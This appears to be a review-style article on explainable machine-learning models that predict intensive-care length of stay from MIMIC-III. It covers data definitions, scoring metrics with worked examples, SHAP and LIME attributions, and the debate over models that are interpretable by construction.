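# Explainable models of intensive-care length of stay on MIMIC-III, and whether clinicians can trust their explanations

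## Length of stay, the MIMIC-III records and how predictions are scored

Length of stay is the time from a patient's admission to discharge. In prediction research it usually means the stay in an intensive care unit (ICU), where a hospital treats patients who need constant monitoring or machines to keep their organs working, and less often the whole hospital stay. Many published models estimate it from MIMIC-III, a public database of patient records from one Boston hospital. Most of these models come with an explanation, usually a list of the patient features that pushed the estimate up or down. Papers often present this list as a reason for clinicians to trust the model, but other researchers doubt that it is. The disagreement depends partly on how a study defines the start and end of a stay, which patients it leaves out, and what score a model would get if it had learned nothing.

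### What hospitals want the prediction for

ICU beds are scarce and expensive. *An Explainable AI Approach using Graph Learning*, which proposes one of these explainable models, cites estimates that ICUs take up to a third of hospital budgets. Knowing when patients will leave would help hospitals plan. Rocheteau, Liò and Hyland (2020), in *Temporal Pointwise Convolutional Networks for Length of Stay Prediction*, suggest booking high-risk elective surgery for days when a bed will be free. Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2017), in *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data*, suggest that managers could use a forecast each morning or at each change of shift to set staffing. Clinicians now make these estimates manually, and the estimates become outdated. Rocheteau and colleagues cite a study in which the average error was 3.82 days.

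A prediction for one patient can also help staff arrange a ward bed or rehabilitation place early and tell the family how long the stay may last. Errors matter more for these uses than for bed planning, where an overestimate for one patient can cancel an underestimate for another. Rocheteau and colleagues tested bed planning by drawing 500 simulated units of 16 patients each from eICU, a database covering 208 American hospitals. Beyond the first day, their model undercounted occupied beds by only about 0.8. But for single patients, long forecasts made on the first day were so unreliable that the researchers suggest telling clinicians not to act on them.

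Predicting length of stay differs from predicting death, which is meant to direct attention and treatment to the patients most at risk. Whether a patient dies depends mostly on the patient, but when a patient leaves the ICU also depends on the hospital, because someone has to decide that the patient can go and a ward has to have room. MIMIC-III has a table that records when staff cleared a patient to leave the ICU and when the patient actually left. *Prediction of prolonged length of stay on the intensive care unit*, a study of severely injured patients, notes that short stays often depend more on free beds than on the patient's condition. If a model uses only blood pressures and laboratory results, explanations of its output cannot identify a full ward as the reason for a longer stay.

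### What MIMIC-III contains

The MIMIC-III records come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) prepares and distributes them. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) reports 53,423 ICU stays by 38,597 adults between 2001 and 2012, plus 7,870 newborns admitted up to 2008. The adults' median age was 65.8 years. Researchers get access by completing a course on research with human participants and signing a data use agreement. The laboratory removed names and shifted each patient's dates by a random amount but kept the intervals between dates, so the length of every stay can still be calculated.

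The database has 26 linked tables. Five of them track patients through the hospital and another five are dictionaries of codes. The rest hold the care itself:

- vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure, which nurses verified roughly every hour
- results from blood, urine and microbiology tests
- drug orders and records of intravenous drugs
- free-text notes, imaging reports and discharge summaries
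- billing codes for diagnoses and procedures

MIMIC-III contains an average of 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory measurements per hospital admission. Some of the other information in the record was not available during the stay. Discharge summaries describe a stay that is already over, and Harutyunyan and colleagues point out that the diagnosis codes have no timestamps, so they don't show when a diagnosis was made. Neither is a legitimate input for a model meant to make predictions on the first day.

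The stay table has 61,532 rows and gives length of stay in fractional days. According to MIT's documentation, ICU admissions within 24 hours of each other count as a single stay. MIMIC-IV, the successor database, counts them separately. A patient who goes to an ordinary ward for twelve hours and then returns to the ICU has one stay in MIMIC-III and two in MIMIC-IV.

MIMIC-IV draws on the same hospital as MIMIC-III. Its version 3.1 covers 94,458 ICU stays from 2008 to 2022 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*). The two databases overlap from 2008 to 2012, and researchers cannot match patients across them because patients have new identifiers in MIMIC-IV. Anyone who trains a model on MIMIC-III and tests it on MIMIC-IV may therefore be testing it on some of the same patients. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues,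 2023) describes a published subset of MIMIC-III that contains only patients absent from MIMIC-IV. Using that subset avoids the overlap, but the test patients still come from the same hospital.

### Ways to pose the question

The plainest version asks for a number of days, once, from what staff know at admission or after the first 24 hours.

Many studies instead predict whether a stay will be prolonged, meaning longer than some cut-off. *MIMIC-Extract* (Wang, McDermott and colleagues, 2019), which presents a widely used program for preparing MIMIC-III data, uses cut-offs of 3 and 7 days. Its models use the first 24 hours of data, and the study includes only patients with at least 30 hours on record. The six-hour gap prevents a model from "predicting" a discharge already under way. The trauma study chose a 7-day cut-off, partly because nearly 80% of its patients had left the ICU by then and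 partly because a model fitted mostly to short stays learns little about why some become long.

The same cut-off can cover different patients in different studies. Wang and colleagues keep only each adult's first ICU stay, provided it lasted at least 12 hours and less than 10 days. Their "more than 7 days" therefore means between 7 and 10 days, and excludes patients who stay for a month. Harutyunyan and colleagues set no upper limit, but drop every hospital admission with more than one ICU stay or a transfer between units.

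A model can predict a band of days, which is less precise than a number of days but more precise than a yes-or-no answer. Harutyunyan and colleagues use ten bands: under a day, seven one-day bands, the rest of the second week, and anything beyond two weeks. They reason that hospitals bill by the day and treat stays of more than a week or two as outliers that call for special measures.

The same benchmark also has a task in which the model predicts the *remaining* stay every hour, from four hours after admission until the patient leaves or dies. This is closest to how a unit would use a forecast. Long stays dominate the data, however, because a patient who stays twenty days supplies about 480 hourly examples and one who stays a single day supplies about 20. In the MIMIC-IV data that Rocheteau and colleagues used, the average remaining stay was 5.70 days, longer than the average whole stay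 of 3.98 days.

### A long tail, and patients who die

Most ICU stays are short and a few are very long. In MIMIC-III the median adult stay is 2.1 days, and a quarter of stays last longer than 4.6. Stays can't be shorter than zero, but complications can extend them by weeks, which pulls the average well above the median. The few long stays also matter most for bed availability. Training a model to minimise squared error in days makes it very sensitive to long stays. Rocheteau and colleagues instead trained their model on the squared error of the logarithm, which measures error in proportion to the length of stay, so a five-day error adds more to the loss for a two-day stay than for a thirty-day one.

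Deaths are harder to deal with. In MIMIC-III, 8.5% of adult ICU stays end with the patient dying in the unit. Statisticians call death a competing outcome because it prevents the event of interest, a live discharge. A patient whom staff watched for two days after routine surgery and a patient who died of septic shock on the second day both have a stay of two days, so a model trained on length alone gets the same label for both.

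Patients who die in intensive care do not always have short stays. Verburg, de Keizer and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of Regression Methods for Modeling Intensive Care Length of Stay*, studied 32,667 unplanned admissions to Dutch ICUs and found a median stay of 2.3 days for patients who died there, against 1.7 for survivors. Patient characteristics related to length of stay differently in the two groups. Chronic dialysis was associated with about 1.9 more days among those who died (an estimate whose margin of error just reaches zero) and 1.2 fewer among survivors. According to the paper, other chronic illnesses tend to have the opposite effect, lengthening survivors' stays and hastening death in those who die. A model fitted to all patients blends these effects, so a statement such as "dialysis added half a day" might be true of neither group.

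Some studies exclude patients who died in the ICU. *Integrating Probabilistic Trees and Causal Networks for Clinical and Epidemiological Data* (2025), which uses MIMIC-IV, excludes these patients along with stays under one day or over 21 days, and splits the remaining stays at four days. These exclusions make the data tidier, but the prediction then applies only to patients who survive, and on the first day nobody knows who will. A bed manager would want deaths included, since a death also frees a bed.

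A model can also predict a curve that gives the probability, for each day, that the patient has not yet been discharged. *Interpretable machine learning for time-to-event prediction in medicine and healthcare* (Baniecki, Sobieski and colleagues, 2023) does this for hospital stays in Warsaw. About 20% of its outcomes are censored, for example by death, meaning the data show only that the patient had not been discharged by a certain day. Censoring keeps the dead in the study, but ordinary censoring assumes that they would otherwise have gone home at the same rate as similar patients who lived. That is hard to believe of someone dying of organ failure. Competing-risk models avoid the assumption by estimating death and discharge as separate outcomes.

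### Scoring a prediction

Three measures recur in this literature. Six invented patients are enough to show how they work.

| Patient | Actual stay (days) | Predicted stay (days) | Absolute error | Squared error | Squared distance of actual stay from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| D | 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| E | 8 | 5 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
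| F | 14 | 9 | 5 | 25 | 81 |
| Total | 30 (mean 5) | | 13 | 45 | 128 |

**Mean absolute error** is the average size of the miss: 13 divided by 6, or about 2.2 days.

**R²** is the share of the variation in length of stay that the model accounts for. It equals one minus the total squared error divided by the total squared distance of the actual stays from their mean, here 1 − 45/128, or about 0.65. A perfect model scores 1, a model that predicts the mean for everybody scores 0, and a model that does worse than that scores below 0. Patient F alone contributes 25 of the 45 points of squared error, which is typical of data with a long tail.

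**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) scores the yes-or-no version. It is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. With a 7-day cut-off, E and F are the long stays, which makes eight pairs of one long and one short stay. The model ranks F above all four short-stay patients and E above three of them, but it ranks D above E. It therefore orders seven of the eight pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.875, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so doubling every prediction would leave it unchanged but make the other two scores much worse.

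These numbers mean little without a baseline. Predicting the median, 2.5 days, for all six patients gives a mean absolute error of 3.3 days, while predicting the mean gives 4.0. The median does worse on R², however, scoring about −0.29 against 0 for the mean. Rocheteau and colleagues found the same pattern in real data on remaining length of stay. In MIMIC-IV, always predicting the median gave a mean absolute error of 4.60 days and an R² of −0.12, while always predicting the mean gave 5.24 days and 0. In eICU, where stays are shorter, the median's error was 2.76 days. The clinicians' error was larger, at 3.82 days, but they were judging different patients, so this comparison doesn't show which predicts better.

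Some papers, such as the one by Verburg and colleagues, use R² to mean the squared correlation between predicted and actual stays, which is never negative and is unaffected by a constant bias. If every prediction for the six patients were exactly ten days too long, the squared correlation would still be 1, but R² as defined above would be about −3.7.

Accuracy, the share of yes-or-no predictions that are right, can mislead when long stays are rare. If one stay in twenty is long, a model that always predicts "short" is 95% accurate but identifies no long stays. Wang and colleagues compared three models for predicting stays over 7 days. Their random forest, which averages many decision trees, had the highest accuracy, 92.3%, but an F1 score of zero. F1 combines the share of long stays a model catches with the share of its long-stay predictions that are correct. The random forest gave no long-stay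 patient a probability above one half, so predicting "short" every time would have been at least as accurate. The neural network had the lowest accuracy, 91.2%, but the best F1. With an AUROC of 0.76, the random forest still ranked long stays above short ones more often than chance would, and a lower probability threshold would have caught some of them while also producing false alarms.

Even when a model clearly beats such baselines, researchers disagree about what clinicians need before relying on it. Some argue that hospitals should use the most accurate model they can get and explain its predictions after training with attributions, which are numbers for how much each feature contributed. Others argue that these explanations can misrepresent the model, so hospitals should prefer models that are interpretable by construction, such as a short rule list or a sum of plotted curves. A third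 group argues that explanations of any kind are weak grounds for trust, which should depend on how the model performs with new patients, in other hospitals and in trials.

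## The case for explaining accurate models after training

The best predictions from hospital records usually come from neural networks or from ensembles, which combine hundreds or thousands of small decision trees. Nobody can read either kind of model directly. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, describe this tension between accuracy and interpretability. They propose keeping the original model and building a second, simpler one to explain each prediction. A hospital could then use the more accurate forecast, and clinicians would still have an explanation to check it against.

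### How much accuracy is at stake

On MIMIC-III, complex models can be much more accurate than simple ones. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) reports an R² of 0.32 for an ensemble of 1,000 small trees predicting ICU length of stay from the first 24 hours, compared with 0.21 for a single tree and 0.19 for a lasso regression, a linear model that drops weak features.

The accuracy gap between simple and complex models also depends on when the hospital needs the prediction. Garber and Okhrin (2025), in *Machine Learning for Intensive Care Unit Length-of-Stay Prediction*, used records of more than 33,000 ICU patients in Bern to predict, each day, whether a patient would need more than one further day. They compared logistic regression with XGBoost, which builds trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. With only the first 40 minutes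 of data, XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.78 and logistic regression 0.67. After two days the scores were 0.68 and 0.66. They then simulated a unit that tries to keep 50 beds full by admitting patients according to predicted discharges. After six days, the unit held 48.6 patients on average with XGBoost, 52.2 with logistic regression and 55.6 with a rule that always predicted the more common outcome. Measured by distance from the 50-bed target, logistic regression achieved most of XGBoost's improvement over that rule.

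The evidence for neural networks is more mixed. *Bridging Graph and State-Space Modeling for Intensive Care Unit Length of Stay* (Zi, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues, 2025) reports an R² of 0.43 on MIMIC-IV for a network that links similar patients, compared with 0.32 for XGBoost. It doesn't report results for a linear model, and the inputs include diagnosis codes, so part of the score may depend on diagnoses made after the first 48 hours. *Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health* (2025) cites an analysis in which deep recurrent networks, which are designed for sequences, only slightly outperformed logistic regression on MIMIC tasks.

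Supporters also argue that simple models can mislead. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. As they made the relationship more curved, a linear model began to give weight to irrelevant features, which helped compensate for the curve it could not fit. Its coefficients described the model exactly but would have misled readers about which features affected the outcome.

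### Dividing a prediction with SHAP

Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a team's winnings among players whose contributions depend on who else is playing. SHAP treats the patient's features as the players, and the gap between the model's prediction for that patient and a baseline as the winnings.

An invented model has two features, mechanical ventilation and age over 75. It predicts a stay of 3 days for a patient with neither, 7 days with ventilation only, 4 days with age over 75 only, and 10 days with both. Ventilation therefore adds 4 days to the prediction for a younger patient and 6 days for a patient over 75. Shapley's rule averages these two increases, one from each order of adding the features.

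| Order in which the features enter | Days added by ventilation | Days added by age over 75 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilation first | 7 − 3 = 4 | 10 − 7 = 3 | 7 |
| Age first | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 7 |
| Average | 5 | 2 | 7 |

Ventilation gets 5 days and age gets 2, which together cover the 7 days between the baseline of 3 and the prediction of 10. For any number of features, the attribution of feature *i* is

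φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where M is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out *i*, and |S| is the size of that set. f(S) is the prediction when the model knows only the features in S, so the second bracket is what feature *i* adds to them. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before *i*. With two features it is one half for each set, as in the table. With three it is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one, and 1/3 for the set of both other features.

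Ventilation adds 4 days on its own and age adds 1, but together they add 7. The rule splits the 2 extra days evenly, so ventilation gets 5 days and age gets 2. Someone who sees only those two numbers can't tell that the factors interact. Lundberg and colleagues later devised interaction values to show this, which here would give 4 days to ventilation, 1 to age and 2 to the combination.

Unlike the model in the example, a real model needs a value for every feature, so it can't make a prediction for a patient with no age. SHAP handles unknown features by averaging the model's predictions over other patients' values, which makes the baseline the model's average prediction. A patient breathing unaided can therefore get a negative attribution for *not* being on a ventilator. For a linear model with independent features, the attribution is the coefficient times the difference between the patient's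 value and the average. If each year of age adds 0.02 days and the average patient is 65, an 80-year-old gets 0.3 days for age. When a model predicts the logarithm of the stay, attributions for that output add to the logarithm, so each one multiplies the predicted stay instead of adding days to it.

The main theoretical argument for SHAP is a uniqueness proof. Lundberg and Lee show that only Shapley values divide a prediction into a sum of feature contributions while meeting three conditions:

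- The contributions add up to the prediction.
- A missing feature gets nothing.
- If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its attribution doesn't fall.

Some older scores fail the last condition. For example, one shortcut for trees could give a feature less credit after the model was changed to depend on it more. But the proof applies only once f(S) is defined, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the two standard definitions for trees give different attributions whenever features are correlated.

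### Making it fast for trees

The number of sets in the formula doubles with each extra feature. The MIMIC-III ensemble described above has 217 features, which form 2²¹⁷ sets, a number with 66 digits. General-purpose versions of SHAP sample the sets, so their answers are noisy. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) introduced an exact method for trees, now known as TreeSHAP.

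A tree sends each patient through a series of splits, such as whether the patient is on a ventilator, to a leaf that holds a number. Computing f(S) means following the patient's own branch at each split on a feature in S and averaging both branches at every other split, weighted by how many training patients took each. Repeating this for every set would take too much computation, but a path with three splits involves at most three features, so a great many sets give the same result on it. TreeSHAP goes down each tree once, tracks the proportion of sets that reach each leaf, and calculates the attributions from those proportions.

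Computation grows in proportion to the number of trees, the leaves per tree and the square of the depth. For 1,000 trees with eight leaves and three levels of splits, that is 1,000 × 8 × 9, or 72,000 basic steps per patient. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that explaining a dataset of 10,745 kidney clinic visits by sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time, and over three years with interaction values. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) has since made the exact calculation even faster.

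### LIME's local imitation

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed a different method, LIME, a year before SHAP. LIME can approximate any model in the neighbourhood of one patient. The software creates thousands of variants of the patient by switching features off, runs the original model on each, and gives more weight to variants that resemble the patient. It then fits a linear model with a few features to these predictions, and the coefficients serve as the explanation. With 5,000 variants and a forest of 1,000 trees, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop.

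In the two-factor example, if all four combinations count equally, the best linear fit gives ventilation 5 days and age 2, the same as SHAP. But it predicts a stay of 9.5 days for this patient, whereas the model predicted 10. Putting more weight on the closest variants moves the coefficients towards 6 and 3, the number of days each factor adds when the other is present. The explanation therefore depends on how steeply the weights fall with distance, which the user chooses. Lundberg and Lee found a weighting that makes this kind of regression return Shapley values, and built a general-purpose version of SHAP on it.

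Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a model may be so nonlinear near a patient that no linear model can approximate it well there. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits and showing the user the result.

### Rankings, and a check that removes features

The explanation in a length-of-stay paper is often a ranking of features across the whole dataset. Researchers rank each feature by averaging the absolute values of its attributions over all patients. A feature that adds five days to the prediction for one patient in fifty therefore gets the same score, 0.1, as one that shifts every patient's prediction by a tenth of a day. To show such differences, Lundberg and colleagues plot each patient as a dot. In data on 14,407 Americans, their plots showed that test results with little average importance could greatly raise the predicted risk of death for a few people.

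Zi and colleagues rank consciousness scores, respiratory failure, kidney injury and the type of ICU among their most important features, and call the predictors clinically meaningful. *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay*, a study of patients with atrial fibrillation, also reports plausible predictors, though its model explained only a modest part of the variation in length of stay.

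Removing features can check an explanation without relying on whether it looks plausible. When Zi and colleagues left out physiological measurements, R² fell from 0.43 to 0.39. Leaving out ethnicity lowered it only to 0.42.

In *Domain-Aware Interpretable Machine Learning Model for Predicting Postoperative Hospital Length of Stay*, Hussain, Scarpa and Boyer (2026) compared such removals directly with SHAP rankings. They studied the hospital stay after surgery, not the ICU stay, in 97,937 adult cases at Seoul National University Hospital from 2011 to 2020. They selected 20 features, partly by SHAP value, using only information from before or during the operation, and trained a CatBoost boosted-tree model. The model reached an R² of 0.61 and a mean absolute error of 1.34 days on held-out patients.

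That score is little evidence of accuracy on very long stays, because the researchers truncated stays at the 95th percentile. The R² and the root mean squared error of 2.05 days imply a standard deviation of about 3.3 days in the test data, while the paper reports 7.4 days for the cohort.

For the comparison, they added up the SHAP values within each clinical group of features. They also left out one group at a time, retrained, and recorded how far R² fell.

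| Feature group | Approximate share of all SHAP values | Fall in R² without the group |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of surgery and anaesthesia | 33% | 0.081 |
| Diagnoses | 26% | 0.032 |
| Vital signs during surgery | 20% | 0.008 |
| Laboratory results before surgery | 10% | 0.012 |
| Type of procedure | 10% or less | 0.014 |

Both rankings put duration first and diagnoses second, and Hussain and colleagues treat them as confirming each other. But vital signs rank third by SHAP and last of these five by removal. Overlap between features could explain the difference, because a model retrained without vital signs may recover much of the same information from the length of the operation. Removal therefore measures whether a group is replaceable, while SHAP measures how much the finished model uses it.

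The design also has a flaw, because after removing features the researchers retrained XGBoost models instead of the CatBoost model whose SHAP values they were checking. The results are decent evidence that duration and diagnosis carry much of the predictive information, but a weaker test of the SHAP values.

### Explanations that change over the stay

One number per feature can't show whether the feature matters in the first few days or in the third week. Baniecki and colleagues' Warsaw model predicts a curve of the probability that a patient is still in hospital. They explain its predictions with SurvSHAP(t), which calculates separate attributions for each day on the curve.

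The researchers' data cover the time from a chest X-ray to discharge for 1,235 patients. For a 78-year-old man, clouding of the lung tissue was one of the most important features. The absence of tubes, leads and other medical devices from the image lowered his predicted chance of a long stay. The researchers also changed one finding in his record and found that fluid around the lungs raised his predicted probability of still being in hospital by 0.125 over the 60 days after the X-ray. Across patients, visible devices were the most important feature and raised that probability by 0.25 on day 20. The ranking of features differed between early and late days.

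Some of this change occurs because everyone is in hospital on day 0 and almost no one is a year later, so no feature can have much effect on the probability of still being in hospital at either end. Suppose one patient has a 10% chance of discharge every day and another has a 5% chance. The gap between their probabilities of still being in hospital is zero at first, 0.25 on day 10 and 0.04 on day 60, although their daily chances of discharge never change. An attribution that rises and falls is useful to a bed manager who needs to know about a particular day, but it doesn't show that an illness acts differently later in the stay.

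The accuracy argument also looks weak on the Warsaw data. Using the findings radiologists annotated, the boosted trees scored 0.652 on the concordance index, which measures ranking much as AUROC does. A Cox model, the standard statistical model for this kind of data, scored 0.642. Adding features that software extracted from the images raised the boosted trees' score to 0.668, but the researchers concede that even this advantage may be negligible in practice.

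### What supporters claim for attributions

The best-supported claim is that attributions expose errors. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a medical dataset in which the patient's identification number happened to predict the outcome. A list of influential features would reveal this problem, but accuracy scores would not. In their own demonstration, a text classifier with 94% accuracy relied on words unrelated to the topic, such as "Posting".

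Lundberg and colleagues tested the idea on a task close to length of stay, predicting how long 147,000 hospital procedures would take. They simulated several years of use and applied SHAP to the model's error instead of its prediction. When they deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms, the overall error did not reveal the swap, but the plot for one of the rooms jumped. Similar plots revealed a temporary fault in the hospital's records system that nobody had noticed, and showed the model becoming less reliable for one heart procedure as technology and staffing changed. The prominence of medical devices in Baniecki and colleagues' explanations is a similar warning, since devices may be a proxy for how ill the patient is. An engineer can use attributions to find where to look for such problems without knowing what causes a long stay, as long as the attributions describe the model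 well enough.

Supporters also expect explanations to help clinicians accept good predictions and reject bad ones. Ribeiro and colleagues imagine a doctor who sees that a model predicted flu because of sneezing and headache, despite the absence of fatigue, and who can then judge whether to believe the prediction. Lee, a co-author of SHAP, still takes this general position, and UW News (2025) reports on a review in which she and two colleagues argue that transparency is a key standard for deploying medical AI. But SHAP values can't show whether explanations have this effect on clinicians. To test that causal claim, researchers have to compare the decisions of clinicians who see explanations with those of clinicians who don't.

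The most ambitious claim is that attributions can reveal risk factors. Lundberg and colleagues write that in medicine the patterns a model uncovers often matter more than its predictive performance. Hussain and colleagues call their feature groups "clinically actionable". *Responsible AI for Sepsis Prediction* describes kidney function, oxygen equipment and fluid balance as determinants of ICU stay, based on a model with a mean error of 2.5 days. If a risk factor is anything that helps identify patients who will stay longer, attributions can suggest candidates, which may be enough for planning beds. Calling a factor "actionable" implies that changing it would change the length of stay, and that requires causal evidence.

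*ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that explaining a predicted outcome answers a prognostic question about which features drive the prediction. The worked example attributed 5 days of the predicted stay to ventilation. Patients go on ventilators because they cannot breathe well enough alone, and the illness behind that would keep many of them in intensive care anyway. The 5 days mix the effects of the ventilator and the illness, so a doctor can't infer from them how much sooner the patient would leave if the ventilator came off today. The same problem arises with low levels of albumin, a blood protein, which Hussain and colleagues link to longer stays. Low albumin often accompanies inflammation and poor nutrition, and raising it might not improve either.

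Even the direction of an attribution can mislead. *cc-Shapley* (2026) constructs a diabetes example in which high values of one variable get negative attributions although the variable does not protect against the disease. This can happen when a model uses one feature to correct for another. For instance, a high blood sugar reading is weaker evidence of diabetes after a recent meal, so the meal might get a negative attribution even though eating doesn't prevent the disease.

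Some researchers are careful to interpret SHAP values as predictive associations, as *Explainable Machine Learning for Predicting Complicated Appendicitis* does, which also models children's hospital stays. Others have developed causal versions of Shapley values, but these require knowledge of what causes what. For a question such as whether earlier removal from the ventilator shortens the stay, that knowledge has to come from a trial or from an observational study that accounts for how ill the patients were.

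## The case for models that are interpretable by construction

A SHAP plot describes a model without making the model itself easier to read. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that when a decision has serious consequences, developers should build a model people can read from the start. She gives no single definition of such a model, because what people can read varies between fields. Usually the developer restricts the model's form, for example to a few rules or a sum of separate terms.

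### Why Rudin rejects explanations added afterwards

An explanation that reproduced everything a model computes would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. Rudin concludes that any simpler explanation must be wrong about the model in some cases. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which those are.

An explanation can match all of a model's predictions and still misdescribe how the model makes them. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a second model could use race to reproduce the predictions. A defendant given the second model as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the prediction was based on race. Similarly, ventilated patients in intensive care are often sedated, so a second model could use sedative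 doses to reproduce the predictions of a model that relies on ventilator settings.

This argument is strongest against methods such as LIME, which fit a second model. It is weaker against SHAP, whose values add up exactly to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, because a summary can omit things without being false. But Rudin also objects that explanations can omit so much that they no longer make sense. That objection can apply to SHAP when its values hide an interaction, as they did for ventilation and age.

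Some of Rudin's reasons are practical. Staff often know things that the database doesn't contain, such as when a rehabilitation bed will be free. If they can read the model, they can check whether it already accounts for this and adjust the prediction if it doesn't. Complicated models also need more inputs, and people make mistakes when they type them in. Rudin cites a criminal-justice score with more than 130 inputs, where an error rate of 1% per input would leave most forms with at least one mistake. This objection is weaker for ICU models that take their measurements directly from hospital records.

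Rudin partly agrees with the supporters of SHAP about using explanations to find errors. One neural network for chest X-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from mobile machines. Rudin writes that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have exposed the problem.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

Few hospitals would want an interpretable model that predicted badly. But Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tabular data with meaningful features. Her example is a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, where the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results and then reprocessing the data improved performance significantly, and the most accurate models were small.

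Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect that readable models can be accurate. Many models with different structures may predict almost equally well on a finite dataset. Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set, and argues that if the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. That is plausible for length of stay, where even good models often leave more than half of the variation unexplained. But the argument doesn't guarantee that an accurate simple model exists for any particular dataset, and Rudin accepts that finding one can take a lot of computing and expert time.

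Rudin proposes that for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Studies of length of stay often don't meet even this weaker requirement. Zi and colleagues, for instance, compared their graph network with XGBoost but not with an interpretable model.

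Researchers who compared the simplest models with complex ones on MIMIC-III found the simplest models less accurate. Boosted trees clearly beat a single tree at predicting length of stay in days. *An Explainable AI Approach using Graph Learning* predicts whether patients will leave the ICU within seven days, and reports an AUROC of 0.729 for logistic regression and 0.810 for XGBoost. Rudin objects to comparisons of this kind, asking whether it is fair to judge all interpretable models by a decision-tree algorithm from 1984.

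Rudin's group has tested newer methods on MIMIC-III, but to predict death in hospital rather than length of stay. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) used records of 30,238 patients to build scorecards that a nurse could add up by hand. The algorithm splits each measurement into ranges, gives each range a whole number of points, and limits how many measurements the card can use. On a card with 15 measurements, patients get no points if they are aged up to 45 and 13 if they are over 80. A total of 36 points means a 3.1% risk of death, and 67 points means 50%.

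The 15-measurement cards had an average AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.795 for SAPS II, an established hospital score that uses 17 measurements. Cards with 40 measurements reached 0.858. Zhu and colleagues say their models perform on par with black boxes, but random forests scored highest in their comparison. The forests needed about a million parameters and the scorecards at most 82, so a hospital that chose a scorecard would lose a little accuracy but have a far simpler model. The trade-off may be different for length of stay, which depends partly on the hospital.

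### Explainable boosting machines

Microsoft researchers developed a design that keeps much of the flexibility of boosted trees. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, call it the explainable boosting machine. It predicts with a sum:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome and β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ is a curve that turns the value of one feature, such as age, into a contribution to the sum. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. The function g sets the scale of the sum. For a stay in days, g can leave E[y] unchanged, and for a yes-or-no outcome it is usually the logarithm of the odds.

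Training starts with flat curves. The software takes one feature, fits a small tree to the model's current errors using only that feature, and adds a small fraction of the result to the feature's curve. It then moves to the next feature and keeps cycling, with up to 5,000 passes in the settings Nori and colleagues recommend for best accuracy. Because each step is tiny, the model doesn't assign the whole effect shared by two similar features to whichever comes first. After fitting the curves, the software looks for pairs of features that explain some of the remaining error. To make a prediction, it looks up each contribution in a table and adds them up.

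In the invented model with ventilation and age, if the four kinds of patient are equally common, the best sum without a pair term is the same as LIME's linear fit, which gave 9.5 days instead of 10 for a patient with both factors. Adding a pair term that adds half a day when the patient has both factors or neither, and subtracts half a day otherwise, makes all four predictions exact. Unlike the two SHAP values, the resulting model shows the interaction as a separate term.

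*Explainable Boosting Machine Predicting Length of Stay After Liver Surgery* (Knøfler, Millarch and colleagues, 2026) shows such curves for real data. The data cover the hospital stays, not the ICU stays, of 915 Danish patients whose bowel cancer had spread to the liver.

| Feature | Value | Contribution to predicted stay (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical approach | Open | +0.6 |
| | Keyhole | −1.2 |
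| | Through the skin with a needle | −1.9 |
| Procedure | Removing part of the liver | +0.5 |
| | Destroying the tumour in place | −1.3 |
| Number of tumours | One | −0.5 |
| | Four or more | +0.7 |

Based on these three features alone, the model predicts that a patient with four or more tumours who has open surgery to remove part of the liver will stay 1.8 days longer than average. It predicts that a patient who has a single tumour destroyed with a needle will stay 3.7 days less than average. Readers can check this arithmetic, which is exactly what the model computes.

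Knøfler and colleagues note that surgeons choose the surgical approach partly according to how complex the tumours are, so its contribution to the prediction may reflect the patients as much as the operation. Like SHAP, a readable model therefore doesn't show what would happen if surgeons chose a different approach. The curves can also contain noise. The one for tumour size peaks at 1.9 extra days at a diameter of 9.5 cm, but the margin of error there runs from −0.1 to 3.9 days.

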